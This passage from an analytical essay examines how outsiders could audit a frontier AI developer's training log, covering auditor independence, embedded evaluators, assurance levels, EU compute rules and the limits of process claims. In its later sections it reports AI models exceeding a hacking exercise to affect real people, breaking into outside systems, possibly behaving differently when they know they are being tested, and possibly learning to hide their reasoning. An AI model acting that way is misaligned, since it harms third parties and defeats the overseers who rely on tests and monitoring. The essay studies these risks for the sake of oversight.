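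| Who gains from a false pass | The candidate whom the fraud helps, and officials who avoid a scandal | The developer, and an auditor who wants more work from it |
| Who gains from a false alarm | A losing candidate, or someone who wants to discredit the election | A rival developer, or a campaigner against the company |
| Who may see the record | Anyone can see the encrypted votes | The auditors whom the developer admits |
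| Who decides a dispute | Election officials, and then a court | Nobody with settled authority |

Some voters would benefit from a false alarm and others from a false pass, so an election has people looking for both kinds of mistake. An auditor rarely benefits from a false alarm, and she could lose the developer's cooperation and her reputation if she raises one. She therefore has more reason to pass the log than to reject it when the evidence is unclear.

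### Why the public cannot do the checking

An election authority can publish every encrypted vote because nobody needs to read individual votes to check the total. A developer could just as easily publish hashes of its training data and checkpoints, but outsiders could not repeat a training step from the hashes alone, and proving a whole frontier run in zero knowledge is still impractical.

Outsiders could repeat the steps if the developer published the actual data and weights. But then rivals could copy an expensive model, and anyone could run it without the developer's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't share all its safety information publicly because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives selected evaluators deep access and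 lets them publish evidence and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also think that many of these details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement.

A few chosen auditors therefore take the public's place. Brightwell, the New South Wales official who planned iVote's 2015 checks, objected that end-to-end verifiable voting would require people to trust a small number of cryptographers. That objection is stronger for training audits. Any cryptographer can check an election's published proofs and contradict the others, but only experts the developer has admitted can check each other's work on a training audit.

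Ballot secrecy protects the voter, who does the checking, from vote buyers and bullies, whereas trade secrecy protects the company being audited. A developer may have a sound reason to withhold a document and also be glad that the auditor won't read it, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

The public could still play a small part. If the developer published a hash of its log every day, auditors and courts could confirm that they had all received the same log, and its entries would stay hidden from everyone else.

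### Choosing and paying the auditor

The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 under an accord with the White House, published on 29 September. Stan reports that they also agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams by the same date, to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, and to aim for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

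According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might still read a good report as a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but a developer could exploit these gaps regardless of her interest.

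Letting the developer choose makes a large difference even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each qualified auditor has a 70% chance of finding a certain problem, independently of the others. If someone picks the auditor by lot, the problem has a 30% chance of escaping. If the developer can sound out three auditors and hire one who would miss it, the chance rises to

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If all three have to examine the log and publish what they find, it falls to 2.7%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated.

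In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories called on AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. The last condition rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still hope that a favourable report will bring another contract.

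Anthropic has acknowledged that payment is a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). An evaluator with that much at stake has a strong reason to keep the relationship going.

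Nonprofit evaluators have ties to the industry too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations depend on charitable money from the same network of donors, and that people move between these organisations and AI companies. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

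The forum has written rules on independence, but a follow-up paper, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), lists gaps in them. The employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. And the rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. Bak-Coleman shows how an evaluator could come under pressure while obeying the rules, but not that one has softened a finding.

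These ties are hard to avoid because few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. The auditors best able to recognise a suspicious log are therefore often former employees of a developer. A strict ban on hiring them would make auditors more independent but easier to fool.

### The replies in "Frontier AI Auditing"

In January 2026, before most of these arrangements existed, Brundage and colleagues proposed safeguards for each of these problems. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they recommended standard terms of engagement and an accreditation programme. They also recommended an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

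To protect auditors' independence, the group recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing in either direction. It has not settled who should pay auditors, and says only that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring.

The group suggests letting part of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full version. An AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly with the auditor, but the system would have to come from someone other than the developer.

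The group also wants auditors to state how much they had to take on trust. Its four assurance levels do this.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's own statements | A starting point for all frontier developers, equal to the best current practice |
| 2 | Samples of logs and other internal records, on the assumption that nobody is actively deceiving her | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
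| 3 | Evidence that could expose deliberate concealment | Not yet feasible, so researchers should run pilots |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible, so researchers should run pilots after level 3 |

End-to-end verifiable voting belongs with the top two levels because it is meant to work even when the authority lies. An ordinary audit at level 1 or 2 is more like iVote in 2015, when voters and parties relied on the Commission for part of the evidence. The levels are useful mainly because they show whether an audit is meant to work when the audited party lies. For example, a reader who sees that an auditor approved a training log at level 2 knows that the approval would mean little if the developer had set out to deceive.

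Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They have relevant experience, but they would also gain from a larger market for audits. They admit that nobody can yet deliver some of the proposed levels, which makes the proposal more credible because a firm selling audits would have reason to leave that out.

### Developers who want to prove what they did

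Some developers have good reasons to want a reliable audit. A company may be willing to limit its training if its competitors do the same, but each would need proof that the others had. The summary of a May 2026 research workshop, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly said they would prefer a collective slowdown, but that competition makes it unattractive for any company or country to slow down alone.

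Governments could be in the same position. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo argues that technical checks would let the two countries limit AI development without simply trusting each other, as earlier checks did for nuclear weapons. The parties would agree on a short list of claims for developers to prove, such as that a run was following agreed code and data, or that certain chips were only serving models to users. Weights, training data and customers' data would stay secret.

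Amodo builds such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Its pilot system works on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing checks on similar equipment while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results even when a check fails. This gives outsiders more reason to believe the results than if Lucid had tested the checks itself.

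These motives weaken the claim that developers and auditors must be opponents, but the auditor still knows no more than before. A developer that broke the rules would also say it welcomed an audit, to appear compliant. A proof that was reliable, inexpensive to produce and protected trade secrets would help, because an honest developer would have little reason to refuse it and a refusal would become suspicious. At present a refusal shows very little, because honest developers can't prove that their training records are accurate either.

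Rival developers could also do some of the checking. They understand the technology and want to find each other's violations, much as party observers at a vote count want to find errors that hurt their candidate. Wilkins recommended that the New South Wales Electoral Commission consider opening iVote's verification to political parties for this kind of scrutiny. But a rival would also gain from raising a false alarm and learning trade secrets, so it would probably have to rely on a third party or a device that revealed only the agreed claims.

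### What other outsiders could check

People other than the developer know something about run 14. According to the log, it ran on 10,000 chips from 3 March to 2 May and used only data set D.

| Who | What they know | What they could check in the log | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owners | Which files they own or supplied | Whether those files appear in data set D | Edited copies, and data sets the developer did not declare |
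| Cloud companies | Which chips they rented out, and when | The number of chips and the dates | What the chips computed |
| Power suppliers | How much electricity a site used | Whether 10,000 chips could have been busy | Which machines used the power, and for what |
| Chip makers | How many chips they delivered, and which keys are genuine | The developer's stock of chips, and signed statements from them | Resold chips, and work that produced no signed statement |
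| Employees | What they built, ran or discussed | Whether the entry matches what happened | Work that colleagues kept from them |

A publisher that licensed its archive to the developer could confirm its part of the record quite easily. If the developer had committed to the files in data set D with a Merkle tree, the developer could prove that any one file was included by sending a few dozen hashes. A publisher that had refused permission would have a harder time, because it would want to show that its files were in the training data although the log left them out. It could compare its own hashes with the declared list, but they would not match if the developer had edited the files even slightly, and files in the undeclared data set E would not be on the list. The publisher would need other evidence, such as long passages that the finished model can reproduce.

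Cloud companies could check quantities much more precisely. Run 14 should have used 14.4 million chip-hours. If the cloud company billed 16 million chip-hours for those chips over the same 60 days, the developer would have to explain the extra 1.6 million, about 11% of the declared run. A power supplier could make a rougher check. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would have needed about 14 megawatts, and a site that drew 5 megawatts could not have run it as described.

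Most of these outsiders can therefore help establish how much computing the developer used, and so whether the log is missing a run. They know much less about what the chips did. Of those in the table, only the employees could say directly whether run 14 also used data set E.

A cloud company that reports a discrepancy may lose a large customer, and an employee who reports one may lose her job. Google and Nvidia both design AI chips and are among the six companies that agreed to hire auditors, so a company vouching for a competitor's chips may be under audit itself. Still, these parties have different interests, which makes a false record harder to maintain.

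### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor could also narrow the gap in knowledge by being present during training. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). He wanted them to examine training as well as finished models, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training and speak directly to employees, but concedes that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

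By mid-October six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, were working inside Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reader of a redacted report has to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for the redactions.

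Evaluators in the building could make a tamper-evident log much more useful. They could collect its latest hash every day, which would leave the developer only hours to rewrite an entry unnoticed. They could ask an engineer about an odd entry the same week, before memories faded. But they would see only what the company's software displayed about the computation on thousands of chips, and six people could follow only a small part of that.

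Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also rejected the comparison with bank supervision, because a bank can't dismiss a government regulator.

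METR has since published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that METR can act independently. The review doesn't resolve the point about authority, because METR still works at Anthropic by invitation.

Karpf (2026) raised a broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he leads the company that Karpf considered to be winning the AI race.

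Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, partly answers these objections. In it, he moved from voluntary steps to an outline for legislation, the details of which Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The plan would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build more capable AI. Amodei argued that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

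Such a law would address Gyges's complaint about authority, since a developer could not legally send its evaluators away. Licensing would also limit the developer's freedom to choose a lenient auditor. But the plan would not by itself produce more qualified evaluators or weaken their ties to the industry, and it would leave open who pays them.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The worry has some basis, because large companies can afford audits that would burden a small competitor. Desai also warns against making audits so expensive that smaller firms can't take part. But the worry is a better argument against costly rules for everyone than against outside checks on the few companies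 that train frontier models.

OpenAI's experience shows why the choice between a promise and a law matters. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four groups that OpenAI signed up in November but judged that their access fell short of Altman's pledge, though it plausibly satisfied the weaker White House accord. Before Apollo Research joined the OpenAI pilot, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo proposed that a developer make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. This would suit a training log well, because an evaluator could try to disprove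 a claim such as "run 14 used only data set D".

### Letting the auditor see less

Some researchers hope to make auditors less dependent on a developer's willingness to share secrets. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to do this on 17 May 2026 at the AViD workshop, which the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits that work without the developer having to reveal its model or the auditor her tests. Keeping the tests secret matters because a developer that knew them could prepare for them, and because some contain classified information.

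Participants also saw an advantage in imprecise instruments. A power sensor gives an auditor only a rough picture of what a data centre is doing, but a developer or a country may accept the sensor for that reason.

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which would let an auditor confirm that the model in use is the one she examined. Developers want this too, because it would help them detect tampering by insiders. But the security features in current chips are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Proving which model is running also doesn't show how the developer trained it. Participants named evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research. Until that research succeeds, an auditor who wants to know what went into a model will have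 to see much of what its developer would rather keep secret.

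## What would a true and complete log still not show?

Suppose an auditor knows that run 14's log is true and complete, and that nobody has altered it. She then knows how the developer made the model, but she can't tell from the log whether the model is safe to release.

### From the record to the result

If 5,200 of 10,000 published votes are for A and the rest are for B, A wins, because the law sets in advance how votes produce a winner. Counts that distribute preferences are more complicated, but the law still specifies each step. Anyone who accepts that the list of votes is correct can apply the rule, and then has no grounds left to dispute the result.

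A complete training log determines the finished weights, much as the ballots determine the winner, but it doesn't show an auditor what the model will do in every situation. Nobody has a rule for working that out from the weights, so developers have to run the model and watch what it does.

Testing covers only a sample of those situations. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 requests. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen test requests all miss it is

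0.9999^3000 ≈ 74%

If the model answers 100 million similar requests, it will do the dangerous thing about 10,000 times. More tests would help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Process claims and safety claims

Audit claims are therefore either process claims about what the developer did, such as "run 14 used only data set D", or safety claims about the model itself, such as "this model has no hidden aims". The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several claims that outsiders could verify now or soon, and all are process claims. They include claims about how much computing power a developer has and how the developer allocates it, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety-testing procedures.

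A log could support four process claims about run 14, with some help from outside.

| Process claim | Evidence in the log | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The run used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | Number of chips, dates and utilisation | Compute accounting for the developer's chips |
| The developer finished its safety tests before release | Order of the entries | Earlier hashes of the log that outsiders hold |
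| The run used the declared data | Commitments to the data, and checkpoints | Repeated segments of the training |
| The model in use is the one the developer tested | Hash of the tested weights | Attestation from the chips that serve users |

It matters whether a developer chooses which test result to publish before or after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints of an unsafe model, each with a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and publishes only the best result. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A complete log would list all 20 attempts.

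The last claim in the table goes out of date quickly. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

Safety claims, such as the claim that the training data were harmless, need evidence beyond the log. A commitment fixes what was in data set D, but somebody still has to examine the contents. At 250 words a minute without a break, one person would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, and a log could prove that a filter ran but not that it caught everything harmful.

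A true and complete log would also not show whether the model has hidden aims. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, might one day let an auditor look for such aims directly. The UN board considers current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties, and adds that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. So a developer could hand over its weights, data and code and still be unable to settle whether the model has hidden aims. Trade secrecy is a separate problem, which better cryptography might solve.

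A developer may also claim that its tests would have revealed any hidden aims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

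A true and complete log would not resolve that disagreement. It could show that Anthropic changed the training between one model and the next, and that the later model behaved better in the test. To learn why it behaved better, researchers would need experiments, such as removing any clues that a model could use to recognize the test.

Readers can also assume that a logged test covered more than it did. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and says in its summary that it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether the model's aims were the intended ones. A log entry recording that METR evaluated the model would be true, but it would not be evidence about whether the model had hidden aims.

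### What the law requires developers to record

Lawmakers can't measure a model's danger directly, so they use computation as a stand-in, as in the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can still argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

The developer works out the figure itself. Guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025 allow two main methods. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The other starts from the model:

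operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion of them, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. That makes no difference to Llama 3.1 405B, but a developer that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the threshold. A sound log would help most in such borderline cases.

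The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation covering how they trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computation and time the training took. They must give it to the Commission on request and publish a summary of the training content. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false or incomplete information.

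These powers give a developer a strong reason not to lie, but they don't enable the Commission to detect a careful lie. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* points out that compute thresholds are enforced through self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. The UN board describes an arrangement that would depend less on the developer. Developers would give notice before a large run, and companies that supply computing power would check that notice before letting the run start.

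US state laws require less information about training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Another California law, AB 2013, comes closest to requiring a training record. Under it, developers of generative AI must publish a summary of the data sets they used.

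None of these laws requires a tamper-evident log of training. The EU's Act requires automatic logs from high-risk AI systems, but these record how the systems operate, not how developers trained the models inside them. Signatories to the Act's voluntary code of practice promise to protect their documentation from unintended alterations, but the code does not require them to give outsiders a way to detect deliberate ones.

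### What METR examined

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good example of how outsiders currently assess a safety claim. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The risk report covered models up to July, including one unreleased model.

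In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw more than the public did, but only Anthropic's account of its evidence. METR's March review of an earlier model (METR, 2026) also used METR's own measurements of what the model could do.

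Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give its models good aims. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

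Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from two earlier models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. In a review of a February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Limited capability may well have been a good reason each time, but it becomes a weaker one as models become more capable,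 and a record of how Anthropic trained a model cannot make up for that.

### Which doubts a sound log would have removed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight claims, so we can ask where a true and complete training log would have helped.

| Anthropic's claim | How much a training log would help |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably can't do much harm covertly | A little, by showing that no test results were left out |
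| 2. Known misalignment will probably do little harm | Very little |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Partly, because one of four supporting arguments is about how Anthropic trained these models |
| 4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations will probably do little harm | Very little |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe if a model is misaligned | Very little, because the evidence is about monitoring and security after training |
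| 7. Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong | Not at all |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low | A good deal, by exposing undeclared data or changes to the code |

The log would help most with the eighth claim, because a complete record would include anything a person did to deliberately tamper with training. Even then, somebody would have to recognise a few harmful examples among the declared data. The doubts METR stressed are mostly about the other claims. If Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, proving that it used them exactly as described would not reduce that doubt.

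The third claim shows how a log could record what happened in training without showing how it affected the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, lists training problems covered in the same report. Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A log could establish when each of these happened and how many steps it affected, but not whether the model had learned to hide anything as a result.

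METR's more intensive work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including figures on training compute. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A log would have made the compute figures more trustworthy, but most of the range in the estimates comes from choices about how to interpret the data.

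METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Whether they had depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which no log records.

Even plain facts can go unnoticed in a true record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' hacking tests and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude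 reviewed. The search found no further incidents as serious, but that finding depends on both the first scan and Claude's reading of records produced by related models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing is the wrong place to start. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Apollo Research, by contrast, wants developers to make specific safety claims now for evaluators to test.

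Cotra is probably right about claims such as "the risk is low", but a claim such as "run 14 used only data set D" is already precise enough to check. Verified process claims would also help the research she wants. If a verified log showed exactly when a developer began grading a model's reasoning, and the developer had kept checkpoints from just before and after, researchers could test both checkpoints and measure what changed.
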